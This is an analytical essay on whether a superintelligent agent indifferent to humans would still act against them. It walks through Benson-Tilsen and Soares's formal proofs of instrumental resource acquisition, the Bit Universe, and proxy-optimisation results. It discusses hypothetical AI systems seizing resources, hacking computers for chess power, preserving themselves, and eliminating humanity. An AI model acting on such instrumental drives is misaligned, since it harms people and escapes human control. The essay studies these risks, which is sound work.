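# Whether an agent indifferent to humans would leave them alone

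## Terminal value, instrumental value and indifference to a region

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in practically every field. Much of the writing on the dangers of such a system concerns one whose goal has nothing to do with people, and which neither likes nor resents them. Some writers find this case reassuring because they expect the system to ignore humans. According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the physicist Frank Tipler took this view in 2015, arguing that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will have no cause to trouble humanity.

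The main argument against the hope that an indifferent agent would leave humans alone relies on the difference between valuing a thing for its own sake and valuing it for its uses. Suppose a builder cares only about building a stone bridge over a river. He doesn't care whether the trees on the hillside above the river are kept or removed. But the hill has good stone in it and the bridge needs stone, so he quarries the hill even though he has nothing against it.

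### The terms

In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions according to the outcomes it expects from them. It need not have feelings, so even a chess program is a simple example. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Terminal value is the value an agent puts on something for its own sake, while instrumental value is the value something has only because it helps bring about something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "final" instead of "terminal" and illustrates the distinction with survival. Humans often value their own survival terminally. A designer could build a machine that puts no terminal value on its survival, but under many conditions the machine would still act to stay in existence because it expects its goal to be less fully achieved without it.

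A region is a part of the universe that one can describe, and act on, separately from the rest. Physics draws no such borders, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit, but the simplification gives an exact meaning to the idea of caring about one place and not another. They number the regions from 1 to n, write s₁ for the state of region 1 and so on, and let the agent's utility be a sum with one term for each region:

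U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is constant, meaning that Uᵢ(s) = Uᵢ(s′) for any two states s and s′ the region could be in.

The builder fits this pattern. He is indifferent to the hillside because he gives it the same value whether it is wooded, quarried or flat. Suppose that value is 0, and he gives the finished bridge 10 and the half-built bridge 4. A wooded hill beside a half-built bridge totals 4, and a quarried hill beside a finished bridge totals 10, so he chooses to quarry. If he gave the hillside 7 in every state, the totals would be 11 and 17, and he would make the same choice.

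An agent that is indifferent to the Earth in this sense assigns the same value to an Earth with eight billion people as to an Earth with none, and would give up nothing to get one rather than the other. Everyday indifference is rarely so complete. For example, most people who say they don't care about a hillside would still walk around a bird's nest there.

Indifference to a region is also a narrower condition than having no preference about humans. The paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's best-known example, has the sole goal of bringing about as many paperclips as possible. It has no preference about humans as such, but it is not indifferent to the Earth. It ranks an Earth full of paperclips above an Earth full of cities, so it has a terminal reason to remake the planet. An agent that is indifferent to the Earth has no such reason, which makes it the most favourable case for the hope that humans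 would be left alone. If even that agent would have instrumental reasons to act on Earth, that hope is doubtful in every less favourable case too.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent could have no concern for humans at all. His more general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. He writes that one can easily conceive of an artificial mind whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build such a mind.

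### Three claims in one hope

The thought that an indifferent agent would leave humans alone sounds like a single claim. It contains at least three:

- The agent has no preference about the region where humans live.
- The agent has no reason to act in that region.
- The agent will do no harm in that region.

An agent's utility function alone determines whether it has a preference about a region. Whether it has a reason to act there also depends on what the region contains, what the agent could do with it, and what it would have to give up to take it. Having a reason here means only that some action in the region would lead to an outcome the agent ranks higher than the best it could get by staying out. Whether the agent causes harm in the region depends on the effects of all its actions, including those it takes elsewhere.

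The quarry example shows that an agent can have a reason to change a region even if it has no preference about what happens there. The state of the hill doesn't itself affect the builder's utility. The whole gain, from 4 to 10, comes from the bridge, and the hill matters because its stone can be moved there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action "purely instrumental" when the agent takes it in one region only to gain resources for use in others. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens within one small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos, because it could use the resources to build defences around the small volume and computers that work out better uses for it. Humans living outside that volume would be in the same position as the hill, because the agent would be indifferent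 to them but would have a reason to take the resources where they live.

An indifferent agent can have a reason to act on a region because it may contain a threat to the agent's plans, as well as because it contains resources. Bostrom mentions both reasons in a footnote, where he says that humans might be potential threats and are certainly physical resources. If people living on a hillside could dynamite a bridge, its builder would have reason to deal with them even if the hill held nothing useful for building.

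An indifferent agent does not always have a reason to act on a region. The builder would have left alone a hillside of mud with nobody on it, or good stone on a slope too steep to make bringing it down worthwhile. Indifference does not logically settle whether the agent has a reason to act, which depends on facts about the particular region. Even an agent with a reason to act may do no harm. The builder might take a few loose boulders that nobody would miss, or buy his stone from the people who live there.

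The inference from no reason to no harm fails in a different way. An agent can harm something without any motive, through a side effect, which is a change it causes that doesn't serve its goal. Suppose the finished bridge has thick piers that narrow the river, and in spring the water backs up and floods a meadow half a mile upstream. The builder took nothing from the meadow and had no use for it, wet or dry, so he had no reason to flood it.

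A change is a side effect if the agent would have lost nothing had it not occurred, and instrumental if the agent would have lost something. The bridge can't be finished without the stone from the hill, but it would be just as good without the flood. One action can have both kinds of effect, as when blasting the rock brings down the stone, which the builder needs, along with the nests on the ledge, which he doesn't. Writers on the subject often use "side effects" more loosely, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares use it for the harm that comes of an AI system's pursuit of its goals in general, including its taking of resources. The stricter use is worth keeping because what the agent gives up by holding back differs between the two cases. An agent that leaves the stone in the hill goes without the stone, while avoiding the flood might have required only one wider arch. An agent with even a little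 concern for the meadow would perhaps build the wider arch, but one that is wholly indifferent to it would not, unless doing so took no extra resources.

An early exchange shows how these claims get confused in practice. In a March 1999 mailing-list post, *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Billy Brown (1999) defended his view that a superintelligence would not concern itself with anything as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom had asked why not, since everyone could be dead if the atoms made the machine even slightly better off. Brown replied that the machine would have a reason not to gather them, because a mind running 10¹² times faster than a human one would find moving matter in bulk agonisingly slow. At that speed, a day's wait would feel like about 2.7 billion years. Brown therefore expected it to convert a few cubic metres of mass into a computer and then leave, either for a custom-engineered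 reality, if physics allows one, or for somewhere with more exotic conditions, such as the surface of a neutron star.

Brown allowed a very small chance that the move to an engineered reality would have side effects that destroyed the Earth, and he concluded only that the odds favoured humans. His argument is weakest where he infers the agent's lack of interest from its speed. A long wait counts against taking the atoms only if the agent's utility function penalises delay and the agent cannot leave machinery behind to do the slow work while it does other things. Bostrom's phrase "however slightly" already addressed this, because a small gain is enough for an agent that has no reason to leave the atoms alone.

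### Early statements of the argument

The usual first example comes from Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report it in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite. A machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, may decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that can search through proofs more efficiently. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a larger version in which the machine uses up the whole solar system, and credits the idea only "possibly" to Minsky. Minsky found such outcomes hard to take seriously because he expected people to test a machine thoroughly before releasing it.

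A machine whose only goal is to prove a theorem is about the clearest example of indifference to a region. Its goal isn't tied to any place and doesn't refer to the Earth, matter or people, so no state of the planet has more terminal value to it than another. The planet matters to the machine only instrumentally, as a means of proving the theorem.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalized the point in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He opens with a chess-playing robot and argues that it will be dangerous unless its designers take great care. His website, Self-Aware Systems, explains the reasoning more plainly. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals to acquire more of these resources. Another account on the site describes the robot finding computers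 on the internet that could help it play better chess. It then has a motive to break into them, even though it has nothing against their owners.

Omohundro's "drives" are tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet most people in modern societies do it because it helps them achieve many different aims. An artificial agent would likewise acquire resources because they help it achieve its aims, whether or not it is greedy. A designer therefore cannot make an indifferent agent safe merely by leaving out greed.

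The best-known sentence on the subject is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People mostly quote the line on its own, but in the chapter Yudkowsky first supposes that the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and can rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky says this is fatal if the AI chooses without considering how the rearrangement affects living things. The claim is about an agent that already has enormous power, and it does not cover how an agent would get that power.

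Yudkowsky later restated the point in economic terms, in a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted and answered on his blog. In this version, leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for the machine, which is whatever else it could have made from the same atoms. The restatement is less vivid, but it makes clear that an agent that spares humans gives something up, and that anyone who expects an indifferent agent to spare them has to explain why it would.

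Bostrom's 2012 paper turned these observations into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. These include self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that this is likely across a wide range of goals and situations, but he attaches conditions. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may find that more of them are not worth the effort. He also concedes that nobody fully understands the strategic complications an agent faces among rivals of similar power.

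Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a chess analogy to argue, against some people's doubts, that we can predict something about how a mind much cleverer than ours would behave. A human playing a far stronger program cannot predict its next move, but can predict with great confidence that it will win. Similarly, they argue, we may have no idea how a superintelligence would acquire resources and still expect that it would. The analogy holds only to the extent that the agent pursues a goal, as a chess program does.

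Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave a formal model to a case that had rested on examples and informal reasoning. In their model, one can prove when an agent indifferent to a region will still act there. Those who still expect humans to be left alone have four main replies. Tipler and others hold that there is so much matter and energy elsewhere that an agent would not need the Earth. Humans may be more useful to an agent alive than dead, for instance as trading partners. An AI system might care about humans very slightly, which could be enough if sparing them required giving up almost nothing. And the AI systems that people actually build may not be agents that pursue one open-ended goal as far as possible.

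## The proof that an indifferent agent can have reason to act

Benson-Tilsen and Soares credit the core idea of their model to Benya Fallenstein. They warn that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The useful part is the list of conditions under which "the builder could use the stone" implies "the builder will take the stone". In conversation, people can easily move from the first claim to the second without stating those conditions.

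### The model

Time passes in steps. At each step, every region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for each region. A deterministic transition function Tᵢ then gives the region's next state, Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ). One action, HALT, is available in every region and requires no resources, so the agent never has to use resources in a region.

The agent also holds a pool of resources, Rᵗ at step t. It can assign each resource to only one region at a time, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Write Rᵢ for the set it puts into region i and Yᵢ for the set that comes back out. Yᵢ depends on Rᵢ, on the action and on the state of the region, and it may be smaller than Rᵢ, larger, or made up of different things. The next pool contains everything that comes back plus everything the agent kept in hand:

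Rᵗ⁺¹ = (Rᵗ minus everything assigned) ∪ Y₁ ∪ Y₂ ∪ … ∪ Yₙ

In the model, resources can be energy or matter, or machines and techniques that make new actions available. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat space travel the same way. The agent cannot affect a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources it needs to get there.

A strategy lists the actions and assignments for every step. It is feasible if the agent has the resources the strategy requires at each step. The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, and the agent carries out a feasible strategy with the highest utility. Because all the sets in the model are finite, a best strategy always exists. There may be several, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which one the agent picks.

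The builder and his bridge fit into this model with two regions, the river and the hill. The values stay as before, at 10 for the finished bridge, 4 for the half-built one and 0 for the hill. Suppose he owns a crowbar and no stone. If he takes the crowbar to the hill he can quarry, which gives him back the crowbar and a load of stone. If he takes the stone to the river he can finish the bridge, which uses the stone up. His plan then runs as follows:

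| Step | Pool at the start | At the river | On the hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | crowbar | wait | quarry with the crowbar |
| 1 | crowbar, stone | finish the bridge with the stone | wait |
| 2 | crowbar | HALT | HALT |

### Cheap lunches

An action in region i is null if nothing comes out that the agent did not put in (Yᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ), and non-null otherwise. Waiting is null, and so is finishing the bridge, because stone goes in and nothing comes out. Quarrying is non-null because it produces stone. A null action can be well worth taking for its effect in its own region, but it brings in nothing the agent could use elsewhere.

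An action preserves resources if it returns everything the agent put in (Yᵢ ⊇ Rᵢ). A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plan for the other regions if, at every step, it uses only resources that that plan leaves idle.

The quarrying in the table is a "cheap lunch" because the builder gets the crowbar back along with the stone. It is compatible with the work at the river because he has no use for a crowbar there. If he could gather the stone with his bare hands, the quarrying would be a "free lunch".

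### From some optimal strategies to all of them

Lemma 1 is about adding a cheap lunch to a strategy that gets nothing from a region. Let b be a feasible strategy whose actions in region i are all null, and let c be a compatible cheap lunch in region i. Let d be the strategy that follows c in region i and b everywhere else. Then d is feasible, and if the agent is indifferent to region i, U(d) = U(b).

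The proof goes step by step through time. A cheap lunch returns everything it borrows at each step, so the agent's pool under d always contains at least what it would under b. The agent can therefore take the same actions in every other region, so those regions end in the same states. Region i may end in a different state, but the agent is indifferent to how it ends, so the total is the same.

If b is optimal, then d is too, because it has the same utility. This proves Theorem 1, which states that if an agent is indifferent to region i, and some cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if a region offers one, the conclusion holds for every utility function indifferent to that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that to rule out such an action,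 one would at least have to check that no plan in the region is a cheap lunch for any optimal strategy.

Theorem 1 guarantees only that at least one optimal strategy includes quarrying the hill, not that the builder will choose it. Suppose he already has a load of stone in his yard. He can then finish the bridge with or without quarrying the hill, for a total of 10 either way. Both strategies are optimal, so he may well leave the hill alone.

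Before the proofs, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources are never detrimental, and that an agent will take any action that increases its pool of resources unless its utility function gives it a specific incentive not to. Theorem 1 does not support that prediction about what the agent will do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a narrower claim in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, about an agent that gains new options while its old ones stay available and keep their value. The best expected value such an agent can reach cannot fall, but it need not rise. They add that acquiring resources in practice takes time and may provoke responses from others, so one cannot treat it as a pure gain in options.

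Theorem 2 gets from "some optimal strategy" to "every optimal strategy" by adding the condition that the resources must be good for something. Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach in the other regions without getting anything from region i. Now suppose three things:

- There is a plan b for the other regions that needs extra resources and reaches a utility U(b) greater than u.
- There is a cheap lunch c in region i that supplies those extra resources.
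- The cheap lunch is compatible with b.

Then, if the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i.

For the proof, let d be the strategy that combines b and c, and let e be any strategy at all whose actions in region i are all null. Let k be the fixed value that the agent gives to region i. In the builder's case, starting with only a crowbar, U(b) is 10, u is 4 and k is 0. The proof compares d with e in four lines:

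1. U(d) = U(b) + k. The strategy d follows b in the other regions, which contributes U(b). Region i contributes k whatever the cheap lunch has done to it. For the builder, this is 10 + 0.
2. U(b) + k > u + k. This is the assumption that the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere. For the builder, 10 is greater than 4.
3. u + k ≥ U(e outside region i) + k. Null actions bring in nothing new, so whatever e achieves in the other regions, the agent could also have achieved by keeping in hand the resources that e puts into region i. By definition no such plan can do better than u. Without stone from the hill, the builder cannot get beyond 4.
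4. U(e outside region i) + k = U(e). Region i contributes the same k to e as it did to d.

So U(d) is greater than U(e), and e is not optimal. Since e could have been any strategy that gets nothing new from region i, no such strategy is optimal. An optimal strategy exists, so it must include a non-null action in region i.

The size of the gain does not affect the result. If one more load would let the builder with stone in his yard add a parapet worth 0.001 to him, then u is 10 and U(b) is 10.001, so every optimal strategy includes getting something from the hill. The strict inequality U(b) > u corresponds exactly to Bostrom's phrase "however slightly" in the 1999 exchange with Brown.

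Theorem 2 also shows that anyone who expects such an agent to stay out of a region must argue either that the region offers nothing the agent could take without losing something it needs more, or that the agent has no use for anything further. *New paper*, a November 2015 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described highly capable agents as nearly always trying to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to outweigh what the agents use up in extracting them. That proviso fairly summarizes the theorem's conditions, but "nearly always" goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't measure how often those conditions hold.

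### An agent that cares a little

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that does have preferences about region i. Let Δ be the largest difference between the values that the agent gives to any two states of the region. For an indifferent agent, Δ is 0. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

U(b) > u + Δ,

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in region i. The proof compares the worst case for d with the best case for e. At worst, d leaves region i in the state the agent values least, and at best, e leaves it in the state the agent values most. Those two values differ by Δ, so a gain elsewhere of more than Δ outweighs any loss in the region.

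The builder gains 6 by finishing the bridge. Suppose he now values the wooded hill at 5 and the quarried hill at 0, so that Δ is 5. Quarrying gives him 10 + 0 = 10 and leaving the hill alone gives him 4 + 5 = 9, so he quarries. If he valued the wooded hill at 7, leaving it alone would give him 4 + 7 = 11 and he would not quarry, unless he had some other way to get stone.

The inequality is sufficient for the agent to act, but not necessary. Suppose the builder values the hill burnt bare at −100, while still valuing the wooded hill at 5 and the quarried hill at 0. Now Δ is 105 and Theorem 3 no longer applies, but he still quarries, because 10 is still more than 9. An agent can care strongly about one possible fate of a region and still have reason to bring about a different one that it minds much less.

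Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will hold back only if its utility function "strongly disincentivizes" the actions. "Strongly" is misleading because the strength required depends entirely on the gain. A builder who wants the stone only for a parapet worth 0.001 would leave the hill alone if he valued the trees at 0.002. Theorem 3 gives no figure for the gain or the disincentive in the case of a real AI system and the Earth.

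### The solar panel

Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain a "cheap lunch" as a plan that eventually recovers the resources it uses. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and later returns it. The example does not satisfy their own definition, which requires every action in the plan to preserve resources. Suppose an agent puts two units of energy into making a panel. At the end of that step it has a panel but not the two units, so the step does not preserve resources, however much energy the panel later collects.

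The definition is this strict because the proof of Lemma 1 requires the agent to have, at every step, everything it needs for its plans in the other regions. If the agent needed those two units at the river before the panel had fully replaced them, the combined strategy would not be feasible.

Taken literally, the requirement excludes almost every real way of getting resources. A mine burns fuel before it produces any ore, and even the builder uses up food before he gets any stone. One simple repair is to make the time steps longer, so that the panel is built and has returned the resources spent on it within a single step. Another is to require only that the spent resources come back before the agent needs them for the rest of its plan. The proof of Lemma 1 still works with that change.

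Theorem 2 needs even less, because its proof uses the cheap lunch only to show that the combined strategy d is feasible. If d is feasible for any other reason, and it beats every strategy that gets nothing new from region i, the same four lines prove the same conclusion. The solar panel therefore shows that the definition does not match its explanation, but the main result still holds.

### Acting in a region and destroying it

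The more serious limitation is that Theorem 2 shows only that the agent will take a non-null action, which is defined very broadly. It includes anything that gives the agent a resource it did not put into the region at that step. If the builder pays the owner of the hill a coin for a load of stone, that is a non-null action, because the builder puts in a coin and gets stone. So is collecting a day's energy from a solar panel on somebody's roof. If data counts as a resource, so is copying every book in a library and leaving the books on their shelves. The action need not be profitable, since swapping ten loads of timber for one load of stone also qualifies.

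Null actions can be destructive. If the builder set fire to the hillside and carried nothing away, that would be a null action. If the fire used up nothing the agent needs, a strategy that includes it would have the same utility as one that leaves it out, so an indifferent agent would have no reason to set the fire and no reason not to.

So a non-null action isn't necessarily harmful. An agent that bought one cargo of ore from the people of Earth and never returned would fit the conclusion of Theorem 2 as well as one that dismantled the planet. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have proved that an indifferent agent can have an interest in a region, but not that it would destroy the region.

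The paper's wording sometimes suggests more than its theorems prove. It says that agents will tend to "seize" resources, but defines this as taking actions that increase the agent's pool of resources, which would include making a good bargain. It also says that powerful agents will have incentives "to reshape the space that humans occupy". The theorems do not prove this, because a non-null action can leave a region's state exactly as it was.

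Benson-Tilsen and Soares need a further argument to get from interest to destruction, which they give in their discussion. An indifferent agent compares ways of getting resources only by what they let it achieve elsewhere. It will trade as long as trading gains it more than force would. If it can gain far more by rearranging the region in a way that humans cannot prevent, it will do so with little regard for whether anyone can still live there. This follows for an agent that maximises utility, but only given the factual premise that the destructive method is available and works better than the peaceful ones, which the theorems do not establish. If that premise is true, indifference makes it more dangerous, because an indifferent agent would not accept even a slightly worse result to use a gentler method.

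### What the model assumes

In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. This leaves out harm through side effects, such as the builder's bridge flooding the meadow. It also leaves out the agent's reason to deal with people who threaten its plans, such as people on the hill who could dynamite the bridge. Both omissions make an indifferent agent look safer than it would be. But the assumption also rules out retaliation against the agent's projects in other regions, which might give it a reason to stay away.

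The assumption that utility is a sum over regions matters less. The proof of Theorem 2 requires only that the agent's utility does not depend on the state of region i. Its utility could combine the states of the other regions in any way. For example, the agent could value a bridge only if there was also a road to it.

The agent stands outside the world, so nothing that happens in any region can damage it, and it needs no power supply or spare parts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this gives the agent a special status in the laws of physics, which makes it awkward to use the model to study self-preservation. They suggest some workarounds, which they call "somewhat ad hoc". The agent could lose all its effective actions if a certain region enters a certain state, as a stand-in for death. It could also be limited to acting once every hundred turns until it has acquired the resources that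 represent computing power.

In the model, the agent also acts in every region at every step, with no limit on its attention, and any resources it doesn't use last forever. Delay carries no penalty because only the final state counts. The model therefore can't represent Brown's argument from the slowness of moving matter unless somebody adds time or attention to the list of resources.

Finally, the model assumes that the agent knows the result of every possible strategy and picks the best one without error. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that the model therefore cannot show when a limited system would begin to act this way. They still think that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation to one very probably would too, provided it could work out how. This judgement may be right,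 but the theorems do not establish it.

Mark Neyer, a former datacenter engineer at Google, thinks that these simplifications matter most in combination. In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) accepts that the conclusion would survive without any one of three assumptions: that the agent has complete knowledge, that it is not made of resources, and that resources never decay. A real system would lack all three advantages. Its parts would wear out, it would depend on power stations and chip factories that it only partly understood, and it could mistake something it needed for spare material and destroy it. The more it owned, the more it would have to monitor. In Neyer's example, an AI plans to extract large amounts of gas from an empty hole because a sensor there has broken. He concludes that such a system might be very gentle, to avoid killing itself by accident.

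Neyer's objection does not refute the theorems, because a plan that wrecks the agent's own power supply would not count as a cheap lunch in any version of the model that included the power supply. He does show that a real agent might find fewer cheap lunches than an all-knowing one and be less sure which ones they are. It is unclear how long that would last. Richard Ngo replied that the argument seemed good against the scenario where an AI suddenly kills humans, but not the one where it gradually automates them away.

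Philosophers have also questioned how much the result shows. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that theorems with such specific assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a general thesis. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls the central claim plausible but not especially novel.

A reader's comment on a 2018 blog post makes the same point about scope more simply. The post, *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, said the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven. The reader objected that the hypothesis is not a mathematical fact, so nobody can prove it. In the reader's view, one can only write down toy models in which something like instrumental convergence happens, then ask how much the result depends on the model's details and how relevant the model is to reality.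 The blogger agreed and promised to change the wording. The reader still expected instrumental convergence to appear in a wide range of toy models and to matter a good deal in reality. The proof of Theorem 2 gives some support to the expectation about models, because so little of the proof depends on how this particular model handles regions, resources or time.

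## How much an indifferent agent would take

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an indifferent agent gets something from a region, but it doesn't specify how much. It holds whether the agent takes a single load of stone or the whole hill. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also describe a small invented universe in which one can count exactly what the agent takes.

### The Bit Universe

Each region of the Bit Universe is a row of cells. A cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, where 0 and 1 stand for two kinds of order and X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one cell containing a 0 or a 1 in each region, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a cell between 0 and 1. The agent's utility is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, summed over all regions, so the agent is indifferent to a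 region with a weight of 0.

Suppose there are two regions of three cells each. Region a starts at 000 and has weight 1. Humans live in region h, which starts at 111 and has weight w. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves h untouched, it has to find its energy in a. It burns one cell there and flips another, which gets it 1 point. Burning the last 0 as well would give it energy with nothing left to flip. If it burns all of h instead, it has enough energy to turn a into 111, which is worth 3 points. The best it can do for each number of cells burned in h is as follows:

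| Cells of h burned | Region a at the end | Region h at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X10 | 111 | 1 + 3w |
| 1 | X11 | X11 | 2 + 2w |
| 2 | 110 | XX1 | 2 + w |
| 3 | 111 | XXX | 3 |

By burning the first cell of h, the agent gains one point in a and loses w, so it burns that cell if w is below 1. It gains nothing from burning a second cell unless it also burns the third. Burning both gains it one more point and loses it 2w, so it burns them if w is below 1/2. The agent therefore burns all of h when w is below 1/2, burns one cell when w is between 1/2 and 1, and leaves h intact when w is above 1. At exactly 1/2 and exactly 1, it has two equally good choices.

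An indifferent agent (w = 0) burns everything in h. An agent with w = 0.4 does too, even though it would prefer h to stay at 111 if it lost nothing as a result.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version for the indifferent agent. If each region has m cells, and the regions other than h start with at least m 0s between them, then every optimal strategy burns all of h or all but one cell. An agent that left two or more cells of h unburned could have done better. If a 0 remained in another region, the agent could have burned one of the unburned cells in h to flip that 0. If no 0 remained, the agent must have burned a cell outside h. It could have saved that cell by burning one in h instead, and used another in h to make sure the saved cell was a 1.

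The condition about 0s matters because the number of 0s measures how much the agent still has to do. If a had started at 111, an indifferent agent would have had no use for energy and so no reason to burn h. If a had started at 110, it would have had a reason to burn only one of h's three cells.

A region's safety also depends on what else the agent could burn. In another of their examples, the agent has a 1 in a region of low weight and a 0 in a region of high weight, and it burns the 1 to flip the 0. If there is also a 0 in a region of medium weight, the agent burns that 0 instead and keeps the 1, because it puts at least some weight on the 1.

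Suppose h now starts at 010, the state its inhabitants like best, and a still starts at 000. Leaving h alone is worth 1 + w to the agent. Burning all of h and setting a to 111 is worth 3. Burning cells in a and using the energy to set h to 111 is worth 3w. When w is below 1 the agent burns h, and when w is above 1 it rewrites h to 111. It never leaves h at 010, because 1 + w is always less than the larger of 3 and 3w. An agent that cares strongly about h can be as unwelcome to its inhabitants as one that doesn't care at all, because w measures how much the agent cares about h, not whether it wants what the inhabitants want.

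Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, no matter what the agent values, it will not leave region h alone. That is slightly too strong, since an agent with w above 1 leaves h alone if h is already at 111. But they also argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, which would make h unlikely to be at 111 already.

The rules of this universe guarantee some of the harm. Burning a cell ruins it permanently, and the agent cannot get energy less destructively, so taking resources from a region always damages it. Theorem 2 does not require this assumption.

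### Variables left out of the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a similar conclusion without dividing the world into regions. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), his comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* for the website Edge, considers a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables that describe the world. Russell wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if people care about one of them. An agent is indifferent to a variable missing from its objective in the same sense that the builder is indifferent to the hillside, but a variable can be a feature of the whole world, such as the number of trees.

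Some writers question how often this happens. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that extreme values are likely if the system pushes something to unusual levels by maximising it, but questions whether they are likely if the system only has to keep its variables at plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, another online essay, objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This objection is close to Neyer's worry about the machine that wrecks its own supplies by mistake.

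Russell's remark also needs a reason why the missing variables would change at all. If changing a variable does nothing for the agent, the agent may leave it as it is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives competition for something scarce as the reason.

In their model, a human cares about L attributes of the world, each represented by a number, and the human's utility U rises with every attribute. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a simplified objective, called a proxy, that depends on only J of these L attributes and rises with each of those J. The robot changes the world gradually and, in the long run, raises the proxy as high as possible.

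Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some room under the constraint, and use that room to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the world could not yet have settled.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, where true utility is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below 0, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A robot that maximises x alone drives y to 0 and raises x to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. This is a loss if both attributes started at 3, but a slight gain if both started at 2, even though all the beauty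 has gone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without limit. It has two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are worth at least u to the human form a compact set. Loosely, if one pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.
- The floor of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Then, for any level u, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to u or below. Conversely, if compactness fails, the robot can push some proxy to its limit without such a loss. One way to satisfy compactness is through diminishing returns. As an attribute rises, the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up must keep shrinking towards zero. This route also requires two technical conditions on the form of U and C.

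Lowering the floor for beauty in Neth's example shows how the loss comes about. With a floor of −5, the robot raises happiness (x) from about 4.25 to 4.32, and the total falls from 4.25 to about −0.7. With a floor of −100, x rises by less than 0.01 more, and the total falls to about −96. The robot gives up 95 more units of beauty for almost no extra happiness because beauty isn't in its objective, so it accepts any loss of beauty for any gain in happiness.

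Neth objects that a high enough floor can prevent the loss, as it did when the world started with both attributes at 2. He also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although optimising a proxy can plainly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Given Actual Balance, the first result alone implies that the robot will eventually make the world worse than it was at the start.

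Neth's version suits human survival better than one based on unlimited loss, because the number of living people cannot fall below zero. Most people would accept that any world with nobody in it is worse than the present one. If so, and if the rest of the model applied, a robot whose objective left out human survival would eventually reduce the number of people to zero.

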